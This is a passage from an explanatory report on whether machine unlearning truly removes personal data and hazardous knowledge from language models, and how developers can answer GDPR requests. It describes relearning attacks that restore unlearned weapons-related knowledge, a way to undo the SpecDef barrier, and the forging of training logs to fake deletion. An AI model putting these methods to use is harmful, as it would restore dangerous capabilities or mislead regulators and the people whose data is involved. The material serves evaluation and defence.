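where β is a setting. This pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods are identical. With β = 1, once the text is a hundredth as likely as it was, the multiplier has dropped to about 0.02 and the weights nearly stop moving. NPO therefore does less damage than gradient ascent. Developers often add a retain term to it as well.

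All three methods reward the model for making the text improbable. None of them measures how close the weights are to those of a model that was never trained on the data, so the information may still be recoverable, as the two-weight model shows. Suppose gradient difference stops when it has lowered Anna's answer by 4 and left Ben's at 3. The weights are then (1, 3), and the model gives Anna's house number as 1 instead of 5. If her number had been 6, the same procedure would have ended at (2, 2.25), and the model would have answered 2. Both answers are wrong, but anyone who knows that the procedure subtracted 4 can work out the true number. Retraining without Anna's record gives (1.8, 2.4) whatever her number was.

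Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn this idea into a definition. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, and θ the trained weights. Unlearning removes the answer if and only if

I(unlearn(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In plain terms, the weights after unlearning should not depend on what the true answer was.

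### Recovering facts from their neighbours

If an unlearned model gives a fact after being retrained on it, the model may have learned the fact again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that do not reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. The retraining could undo whatever was hiding the facts in the fifth group, but it could not teach them to the model. Similarly, if a model gave every house number as 4 too low, someone who knew Carl's number could spot the error and correct the model's answer for Anna.

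They measured success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including gradient difference and RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states when it reads text from the forget set. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because the questions were multiple-choice, and guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. Still, accuracy returned close to its original level. With RMU, much of it returned even when the unlearning had been strong enough to severely damage the model's performance on other material.

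The result was different for invented people's years of birth, which the researchers had added to the model in a short extra round of training. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, not far above the rate from guessing. This is encouraging for personal data, since a year of birth attached to a random name is more like a phone number than a historical date. However, Deeb and Roger suspect that the extra training changed the model only superficially, so it was easy to reverse. They warn that tests on such added facts can make unlearning look better than it is. Many standard tests of privacy unlearning, including TOFU, add invented people's details to the model in this way.

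Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training a model on public text loosely related to the forget set can bring unlearned information back, even when the text does not contain the answers. They trained a model on material about Harry Potter, made it unlearn that material, and then trained it briefly on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. When the unlearning had been light, the model produced her name again in more than 70% of tests. Stronger unlearning made the name harder to recover.

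They also ran a simpler experiment on lists of first names that contained the pair "Anthony Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained the model on text that contained "Anthony" but not "Mark". The pair came back in 100% of tests if it had originally appeared seven times in each list, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. A detail that appears with a name only once in the training data may therefore be harder to recover than one repeated on many pages, though lists of names are a crude stand-in for web text.

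Researchers disagree about why unrelated text has this effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic, and reports that varying the sentence structure in the forget set suppresses the effect. If that is right, part of the problem comes from the unlearning data and may be fixable.

Other studies have looked inside unlearned models instead of retraining them. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that a simple linear calculation on a model's internal states could still recover information about the forgotten data. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning barely changed the states in the first two-thirds of the layers and mostly affected the last layers, where the model turns its internal states into words. *Understanding Empirical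 Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) detected supposedly erased knowledge directly in the weights, and found that further training on other data tended to restore the way the network had originally encoded it. That study does not establish whether the same happens in the larger models people use.

### Unlearning without the rest of the data

Gradient ascent needs only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that, for many learning methods, no unlearning method with only these two inputs can guarantee a result close to retraining unless the model stores more about its training data than it normally would.

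The two-weight model has the same problem. Training on Anna's and Ben's facts gives the weights (5, 0), and so does training on Anna's fact alone. Someone who receives these weights with a request to delete Anna's record cannot tell which dataset produced them. The correct result is (1.8, 2.4) if Ben's record was in the data, and the untrained model, (0, 0), if it was not. A method that receives the same inputs in both cases must give the same output, or the same distribution of outputs, so it cannot be right in both.

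The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method has no access to the remaining data, earlier saved weights or training logs.
- The guarantee covers every possible dataset and every deletion request up to a certain size.
- If the request is to delete nothing, the method leaves the model nearly unchanged. Without this condition, a method could pass by returning the same useless model every time.

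Suppose N datasets all produce the same trained model, but retraining after the same deletion would give N clearly different models. Let ε measure the worst gap between unlearning and retraining, with 0 for a perfect match. (The paper measures the gap with Rényi divergence, which depends on a parameter α greater than 1.) Let u be the chance that a request to delete nothing moves the model a noticeable distance. For a learning method that involves no chance, ε must be at least as large as both of these quantities:

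log N + (1/γ) × log(1 − u)

(1/γ) × log((N − 1)/N) − log u

where γ = (α − 1)/α. With two datasets, α = 2 and u = 1%, the second quantity is about 3.2, so no such method can guarantee anything close to a perfect match. As u shrinks toward zero, the second quantity grows without limit. The more faithfully a method leaves a model alone when it has nothing to delete, the worse its guarantee becomes for these datasets.

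Radić and colleagues then calculated how much a model would have to store for the guarantee to be possible. One of their examples is a very simple learner that looks at a list of positive examples on a number line and keeps only the smallest. If someone deletes that number, the correct new answer is the next smallest, which the model no longer has. For n records drawn from N possible values, the ordinary model holds log₂(N/n) bits of information about its data. To support the exact deletion of up to m records, where m is at most half of n, it must hold at least

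m × log₂(N/n) bits

For 1,000 records and about a million possible values, the ordinary model holds about 10 bits, but supporting the deletion of any 100 records takes at least 1,000 bits.

A model that stores very little about individual records may be impossible to correct when one of them must be deleted. The developer has to keep the missing information, either in the model or outside it, which is awkward for privacy because it means keeping more data in order to delete some.

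The theorem does not rule out unlearning for a developer who still has the rest of the training data, and gradient difference already uses some of it. The limit matters more for someone who has only a downloaded model's weights. The paper's examples use simple learners, not language models. A large model may already memorize enough to support many deletions, and the paper leaves open whether any method could use that.

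### Dangerous knowledge

A random phone number is hard to reconstruct once it is removed because its digits do not follow from anything else the model has learned, although Bogen and colleagues note that a model could still happen to generate them. Knowledge of how to make a weapon, by contrast, consists of related facts, many of them ordinary science. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing the formulas would leave the chemistry needed to derive them, and removing that chemistry too would raise the same problem as an overly broad filter.

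Experiments on ordinary facts show the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a fact that seems to be gone can be inferred from related knowledge in the model, even when the model holds that knowledge with little confidence. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping the chains of reasoning that lead to a fact and removing the smallest set of supporting facts needed to break every chain. This makes the model forget the fact more thoroughly than removing the fact alone, but students and doctors would probably need some of the facts that support dangerous knowledge.

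Some personal data can also be inferred from related information. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model retrained without a person's records still infers that person's health status by combining what it learned about similar people with details in the user's prompt.

Researchers usually measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Many methods now bring a model's score close to the 25% expected from guessing while largely preserving its general knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports a recent example. However, a low score does not show that a method has removed any knowledge. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% without changing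 any weights. It redirected the model's internal states as it ran, so switching the redirection off would restore the original model.

The strongest test of how long this suppression lasts is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026). They further trained models that had been through existing unlearning methods, at several speeds, and counted the steps until each scored above 60% on the biology questions. The table gives the average step counts at the highest speed for some of these models.

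| | Score before further training | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2% | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 50 |
| TAR, designed to resist further training | 29.0% | 66 |
| A model trained on filtered data | 40.8% | 126 |

None of the existing methods withstood this training once the researchers varied its speed. But the training used the benchmark's own questions, and the 60% target was higher than the original model's score, so every model must have learned something new. The experiment therefore does not show that all of the recovered knowledge had remained in the weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests of this kind because they may teach the model the answers again. The filtered model is the natural comparison, since it had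 little of the knowledge to begin with. It took about twice as many steps as the most resistant unlearned model, but it is also a different model from Llama, so some of the gap may have other causes.

Hu and colleagues used general public text on the subjects to avoid giving the answers away. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10 for relevance and quality. For the model unlearned with gradient ascent, the average grade rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close to its level before unlearning. Since the unlearned model often wrote nonsense, part of the rise may reflect a return to fluent writing rather than the recovery of particular facts. RMU held up better in one respect, because the researchers could restore the model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences on the subject.

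Newer methods are designed to resist further training. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model unlearned with NPO scored 63% on the biology questions after further training on 60 samples from the forget set. With an added protective step, it scored 36%. The improvement is substantial, but 60 samples is a mild attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents another such method and warns developers not to rely on unlearning as a complete safety guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed methods published up to mid-2026 and found none that makes a language model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

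How robust unlearning must be depends on who has the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can train a published model further, so its unlearning has to withstand attempts to reverse it. A company that keeps its model private can refuse to let customers train it, in which case unlearning may only have to withstand prompts designed to extract the information.

### When hiding is enough

Hiding information still makes it harder to obtain. Most chatbot users will never train a model, so they can't get an answer that the model no longer gives to ordinary questions. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. They prefer removal because developers have repeatedly overestimated how well their models resist attempts to get around safeguards.

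Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression and argue that neither can replace the other. The two can conflict, because a filter that blocks someone's address needs some record of the address to recognise it. They think people often care mainly about what the model outputs.

However, hiding information can make it only slightly harder to recover. In the experiment by Rosati and colleagues, recovery took a few dozen more training steps. The same researchers built a much stronger barrier, called SpecDef. It multiplies parts of some weight matrices by a very large number and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers hardly change but further training becomes unstable. At strong enough settings, further training broke the model before it could recover the knowledge. But SpecDef removes nothing, so a model's resistance to further training doesn't prove that the information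 is gone. The researchers also prove that a skilled attacker can undo SpecDef by making the model larger.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to get much closer to removing information. They first tested whether a model that behaves as if it has lost information has actually lost it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

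A new model trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three models had behaved alike beforehand, but only the formerly bilingual one learned Korean quickly, so the difference must have come from something left in its weights.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Lee, Foote and colleagues propose distilling a model after unlearning. The unlearned model no longer expresses the unwanted knowledge, so the new model has little opportunity to learn it. In their tests on Korean and on arithmetic, the distilled models resisted relearning far better than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as well as models trained on filtered data.

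Distilling into a completely new model costs almost as much as retraining. The researchers therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and with α and β both equal to 1 it is completely random. Distillation then repairs the damage. Larger values of α gave more resistance but required more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering requires labels for all of it.

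The results on dangerous knowledge were weaker. On a model with 2 billion weights, distillation made unlearning harder to reverse, but the model's general knowledge score fell by nearly 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they used too little text, only 0.015% as much as in the model's original training. Their clearest successes involved removing a whole language or a type of arithmetic. They did not test whether distillation removes one person's details while keeping similar details about others, and few developers would distill a model again for each removal request. A developer who already plans to distill a model could first unlearn the information covered by all the requests received so far.

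### A test that separates removal from hiding

Deeb and Roger's definition suggests a practical test. Before training a model, researchers could add several thousand invented people to its data, each with a random phone number, and mention each person as often as real people appear on the web. After training, they would apply an unlearning method to all the numbers. Then they would give an attacker the weights and half the numbers, and ask for the other half.

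Because the numbers are random, the researchers could calculate how often an attacker would succeed by luck without retraining the model. If the weights contain nothing about the numbers, an attacker who must pick each person's number from a list of 100 should be right for about 10 people in every 1,000. Thirty correct answers in 1,000 would be strong evidence that unlearning had hidden at least some of the numbers rather than removing them.

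The attacker should be free to try every method that has worked before, including further training, unusual prompts and reading the model's internal states. Otherwise a barrier such as SpecDef could pass the test by blocking only one of these methods. The researchers should also check that the attacks can recover information known to be in the model. Deeb and Roger did this by storing birth years in the first half of a model's layers and then hiding them by changing only the second half. Accuracy was 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%.

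Testing whether dangerous knowledge has been removed requires a different comparison, because that knowledge does not divide into random, independent facts. Researchers could train two models of the same design, one on all the data and one on data without the dangerous subject. They would then apply unlearning to the first model and train both on the subject. If the unlearned model learns it faster, something useful was left in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues ran this comparison on a model with 100 million weights, using Korean as the subject to be unlearned. Running it on a model of commercial size would require retraining the model without the dangerous data, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

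## Whether anyone can show that information is absent

A developer who says that a model no longer contains Anna's address is claiming that nobody could find it there by any method. The EDPB's test for an anonymous model requires the same kind of claim about everyone in the training data, and safety assessors want a similar assurance about hazardous knowledge. Evidence for such claims can come from extraction attempts, membership inference, inspection of the model's internals, or the training process.

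### Failed attempts at extraction

One successful extraction proves that a model contains a detail, if a comparison with unseen text rules out a lucky guess. A failed attempt shows only that one prompt, with one way of choosing tokens, did not work. Cooper and colleagues point out that their statistical test limits false claims of memorization but not how much memorized text it misses, so a passage that fails the test may still be in the weights.

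*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information models encode but don't express. The researchers asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing.

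They then ranked the answers to each question in two ways. External rankings used only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. The internal ranking came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether an answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned these answers itself. They scored each ranking as follows:

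K = pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one ranks higher ÷ all such pairs

For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. That gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model was more likely to produce the right answer than the wrong one in only three pairs (K = 0.375), and "BMW" had a probability of 0.76. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight pairs (K = 1), although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

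The probe scored higher than every external ranking for all three models and all four types of question. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This fell to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

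Chance may explain part of the 9%. If a model produced only ten different wrong answers to a question, a random ranking would put the right answer first about 9% of the time. The average gap is stronger evidence, because a random ranking has an expected K of 0.5 regardless of the number of answers.

The probe can also identify the correct answer only if that answer is among the candidates it is given. This protects phone numbers better than dates of birth, because there are few enough possible dates for an attacker with the weights to score them all. But an assessor who sampled 1,000 answers without finding the correct one would have been wrong to conclude that the information was absent.

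Repeating a test many times gives a statistical limit on how often a model produces something, but only for prompts like the ones tried. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, asked three commercial chatbots for stories and practical advice, and none of the 300 responses solved a problem through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. The 95% confidence interval put the true rate at 1.2% or less. When Shigemura asked directly for examples of such solutions, the same chatbots gave them in 80–87% of attempts, so the 1.2% limit did not hold for direct requests. The study was small, and one person judged all the responses.

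### Weak results from membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's behavior on a record to infer whether the record was in its training data. The model does not have to output anything private. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA, on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. LiRA needs reference models, each trained on a random half of a collection of text, so that about half of them were trained on any given record. The attack checks whether the target model's loss on that record is more like the losses of the reference models trained on it or of those that were not. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 for each attack.

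They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random training record gets a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. For models trained with one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and the largest model scored 0.553. Training a 140-million-weight model with ten passes through the same data raised its AUC to 0.797.

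A developer might cite a figure like 0.553 as evidence that a model retains almost nothing about individuals. But an average can hide people who are completely exposed. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of training records with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

which looks like failure. If the training data had one record for each of 100 million people, the attack would still identify a million of them.

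A weak result may also reflect a weak attack. Nobody outside a large company can afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model, and Hayes and colleagues note that attacks that need less computing often do barely better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8, but they compared training text with newer text, so the attacks may have detected the difference in date. Even the strong attack was unstable on individual records. For many of them, training the model again with the data in a different order could change whether the attack classified them as training data.

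Whether a record was in the training data is also a different question from whether anyone can extract it. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA scored highest for one model, 713 were in the training data, yet even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Information can also be obtainable when membership is undetectable, as in the two-weight model, which gives Ben's house number correctly although no membership test could detect his record.

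### Looking inside the model

An assessor might hope to avoid guessing at prompts by reading the model's internal states. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool for this, approximate the list of numbers x that a layer computes as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is meant to represent one feature, and z is its strength. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. The approximation leaves an error, and an assessor who reads only the labelled features misses whatever the error contains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) called this error "dark matter" and traced it partly to features missing from the autoencoder's list.

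The usual measure of a sparse autoencoder's error can make the error look much smaller than it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained an autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variation in a layer's activity. But about 99.9% of that variation lay along a single direction, caused by a few extremely large values. Outside that direction, the autoencoder left 33% of the variation unexplained, and the share ranged from 12% to 33% across the models they tested. Removing the dominant direction before training cut the error by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the others.

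The part that autoencoders miss probably includes a disproportionate amount of rare and specialised information. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained for a particular domain explained about 15–20% more of the variation than general-purpose ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could find them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Real network activity may be structured differently, but a private person's address is rare in any training data.

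Two autoencoders trained on the same model also produce different lists of features. When Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights, an autoencoder with 131,000 features shared just 30% of them with another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur carry most of the information the model uses for its predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The recurring features may therefore be enough for studying a model's general behaviour, but they are less helpful for finding one phone number, which could easily be a rare surface pattern.

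A search for a known feature can therefore miss information that is in the unexplained part, or that the model represents with several features whose labels look harmless. Autoencoders also describe a model's activity, not its weights. A fact about Anna may not appear in that activity until an input triggers it, so this method still depends on finding the right prompt.

### Traces left in the weights

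Hong and colleagues searched the weights directly, in work first released as *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024). In two 7-billion-weight models, they found value vectors for single concepts by translating weights into words. A vector for Harry Potter, for instance, favoured "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". To check that a vector mattered, they added random noise to it and kept it only if the model's answers changed for that concept but not for others, which left 285 vectors.

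They then applied several unlearning methods and compared each vector's 200 top words before and after, using Jaccard similarity, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the Llama model, the similarity was at least 0.98 after gradient ascent, gradient difference or negative preference optimization, so at most about two of the 200 words had changed. MEMIT lowered the similarity to 0.73–0.81, and damaging the vector itself lowered it to 0.02.

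The surviving vectors could still be activated. On ordinary questions about a concept, unlearning with gradient difference had reduced the average activation of its vector from 2.50 to 2.14. A prompt written to get around the unlearning raised it to 3.07, above the original model's 2.50 on ordinary questions.

Finding a trace of a concept is good evidence that unlearning was incomplete, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it succeeded. Damaging a concept's vector lowered the models' scores on questions about that concept by only 50–70%, and Hong and colleagues infer that other weights also hold information about it. They examined only feed-forward layers, and only concepts with a readable vector. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures whether unlearning changed the model more around the unwanted concept than around related knowledge. This can reveal collateral damage,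 but it does not establish that the concept is gone.

### The same weights with or without a record

Someone who could read every weight perfectly still might not be able to tell whether a record had influenced them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training real neural networks on different data can produce weights so close that no practical check could distinguish them. This is the same ambiguity we saw with Ben's record in the two-weight model.

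Each step of gradient descent uses the average correction from a batch of examples. Suppose one batch contains Anna's record and another example, and their corrections to a certain weight are 2 and 4. A second batch, without Anna's record, has corrections of 1 and 5. Both average 3, so they change the weight by the same amount. A developer who wanted to avoid unlearning could leave the model unchanged and rewrite the training log, replacing every batch that included Anna's record with one that gives the same update without it. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

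Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If g is the average correction from b random examples, μ is its expected value and σ² measures how much individual corrections vary, then

P(|g − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ² ÷ (b × ε²)

As the batch size b grows, nearly every batch gives almost the same correction, so a substitute becomes easy to find. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They tried random substitutes for batches of 1,000 images, and the closest reproduced a training step to within about 0.000001.

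Later work suggests that forging a convincing log is harder than this. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that a careful checker could detect existing attacks because the substituted batches do not match closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that suitable substitutes are rare, although it considers only single replacements. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that a developer ran an unlearning procedure and includes defences against two known forging methods.

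These replies make training logs more trustworthy, but checking the weights alone is still not enough. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure, which is that it ran an algorithm designed to remove a record's influence. Somebody else must then verify that the developer ran it. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can often detect from a model's outputs that the model has undergone unlearning. This could expose a developer who did nothing, but it cannot show that the procedure removed the right information.

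Differential privacy avoids the problem because its guarantee was always about the procedure. Nobody can confirm it by examining one finished model. If the developer ran the training correctly, however, the limit holds against every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. With ε = 2, and leaving aside the tiny allowance δ, someone who starts with even odds that Anna's record was in the data can never become more than about 88% sure:

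e² ÷ (1 + e²) ≈ 0.88

An AUC close to 0.5 provides no such ceiling, because it describes only the attack that produced it.

Some unlearning methods have a similar guarantee. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) introduces a way to test such claims. The test repeatedly trains a model on a random part of some candidate data, then unlearns that part. An auditor who sees only the result guesses which data was included. If the guesses are right too often, the guarantee can't hold for any ε below a certain value, which is called a lower bound. On images and Shakespeare's text, the lower bounds were often above 50 for methods without a proof, and very small for methods with one. An ε of 50 offers effectively no protection, because it would allow some outcomes to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as they should be.

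The audit can refute a claim but cannot confirm one, because a small bound may only mean that the auditor guessed badly. It also requires many rounds of training, which would be too expensive for a large language model.

### Insignificant risk instead of certainty

Requiring proof that information is absent might seem too strict, because neither the GDPR nor safety assessors require certainty. The GDPR's test is whether the likelihood of obtaining someone's data is insignificant, and safety assessors judge whether a risk is acceptable. No finite number of failed attacks can prove absence, but failures can make it less likely that the information is present.

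How much less depends on how good the attack is. Let q be the probability, before testing, that a model contains a detail, and s the chance that the test would find it if it were there. If the test never gives a false alarm, the probability after a failure is

q × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − q × s)

Let s be the chance that a test finds the information if it is present. If the probability that the information is present starts at 50%, a test that finds nothing lowers it to about 9% when s is 90%, but only to about 47% when s is 10%. Running the weaker test a hundred times may hardly help, because similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason. A report of a thousand failed prompts is therefore of little use to a regulator unless the assessor also estimates s.

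Developers can estimate s by planting details of invented people in the training data, as in the test that separates removal from hiding, and mentioning some people once and others tens or hundreds of times. If the assessors recover most of the planted phone numbers that appear ten times, their failure to recover real numbers that appear about as often is some evidence that the model doesn't contain them.

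A reasonable body of evidence would start with the developer's answers to the EDPB's questions about data sources, filtering and differential privacy. The developer should also explain how it handled duplicates and what any privacy guarantee counts as one record. An independent party should check all these answers. Outside testers should then attack the model with the access a real attacker would have. For published weights, that includes further training and probes of the kind Gekhman and colleagues used. The testers should report how much effort they spent and compare their results with those for people who were not in the data. They should also focus on people whose details are repeated most often, because a random sample could easily miss them.

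Tests for hazardous knowledge should measure whether the model can help with a dangerous task, since it may be able to work out facts it never stored. Comparing it with a model trained on data with the hazardous text filtered out would show how much of that ability depends on that text.

Any such assessment can become outdated when someone invents a better attack. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it and withdraw it if necessary, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall every copy. That developer has more reason to rely on evidence from the training process, because such evidence does not depend on guessing future attacks.

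## How developers can answer access, correction and erasure requests

Suppose Clara Weiss, a physiotherapist in Graz, asks a chatbot about herself with web search turned off. It gives the wrong birth date, 4 March 1985, and her correct home address. She asks the developer to send her a copy of whatever it holds about her, correct her birth date and erase her address.

Article 12 of the GDPR gives the developer one month to tell the person who made a request what it has done, or three months if the requests are complex. Months can pass between training runs of a large model, so retraining will often miss the deadline.

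In this example, Clara's address appeared in a tennis club's newsletter, and three other websites copied it. No web page gives the wrong birth date, so the model must have guessed it or confused her with someone else. Neither Clara nor the developer knows any of this yet.

### Access: finding out what the developer holds

Article 15 entitles Clara to a copy of her personal data and to any available information about where it came from. The developer can search its records of her chats, its training data and the model itself.

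A developer may first reply that it cannot tell which data relates to the person making the request. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July, allow this reply within limits. If a developer has no need to identify the people in its data, it does not have to collect more information just to handle their requests. It can decline requests for access, correction or erasure until the person supplies details that make identification possible.

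Clara could therefore send the newsletter's web address, if she knew it. The EDPB recommends that developers publish a searchable list of the addresses of the pages they scraped, with collection dates. If a developer obtained a dataset from another company, it should also tell people how to contact that company.

Searching the training data for "Clara Weiss" might return 900 documents, most of them about a novelist with the same name. Adding "Graz" to the search would exclude most of the documents about the novelist, but also miss a page that mentions only "Ms Weiss from the tennis club". The newsletter probably also contains other members' addresses, which the developer would have to black out because Article 15 does not allow a copy to harm other people's rights.

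A search of the training data does not show what the model learned from it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in February 2025 that developers of generative models prepare a set of questions to check what a model has memorized about someone. Developers have the weights, so they can also compare the probability the model gives Clara's real address with the probabilities it gives other addresses on her street, much as WikiMem does for other facts. If the model gives her house number a probability of 0.6 and every other number less than 0.02, it has probably learned the address.

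Such tests do not change the weights and cannot produce a complete copy of the information in the weights. An honest reply would list the documents the developer found, the questions it asked the model and the answers it got, and would say that the model may contain other details the developer did not find. The Hamburg authority would expect less, since it recognises no right of access to the weights.

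Access was also part of a complaint that the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed against OpenAI in April 2024. The complainant was a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI did not adequately disclose what data it held, where the data came from and who had received it.

### Correction: the wrong birth date

Clara can have the date corrected under Article 16. The EDPB confirms that accuracy matters for training data and that, if a developer expects a model on the market to output personal data, the output must also comply with the accuracy principle.

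The right repair depends on the cause of the error. To find the cause, the developer could ask the model for Clara's birth date 100 times, in several wordings. If the model answers "4 March 1985" 90 times, it has a stable false association, and a tool such as ROME might replace the date with the correct one. If the answers are scattered over dozens of dates, there is no single wrong date to replace. Blocking "4 March 1985" would then achieve little, because the model would produce another date.

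Correcting the training data would not help either, since no document contains the error. The developer could add a page with the right date and train on it, but a single mention might have no effect, and many repetitions would make a private person's birth date easier for strangers to extract. The developer could instead have the chatbot check a separate list of corrections before answering. This would work immediately without changing the weights, but the developer would then hold a new record of Clara's birth date. For someone who is not a public figure, the most sensible result is usually for the chatbot to answer "I don't know."

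In 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data. One of its conditions for lifting the ban was a tool that let people have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI told the authority that it could not yet correct inaccuracies but had introduced a way to request erasure. The Garante let the service return but said it would continue its investigation.

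OpenAI has since made the same offer in its privacy policy. It warns that it may be unable to correct every error and lets people ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's output instead. The noyb complaint shows why removal may not satisfy someone. OpenAI said it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong birth date without also blocking other information about the complainant. As a public figure, the complainant had an interest in people being able to find that other information.

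A second noyb complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a more damaging error. In response to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, ChatGPT had generated a false story that he had murdered two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the accusation. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and that a general warning about mistakes does not excuse a false statement about a person. It is hard to test from outside whether the information remains, because a correct answer may come from a web page even if the weights have not changed.

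### Erasure: the home address

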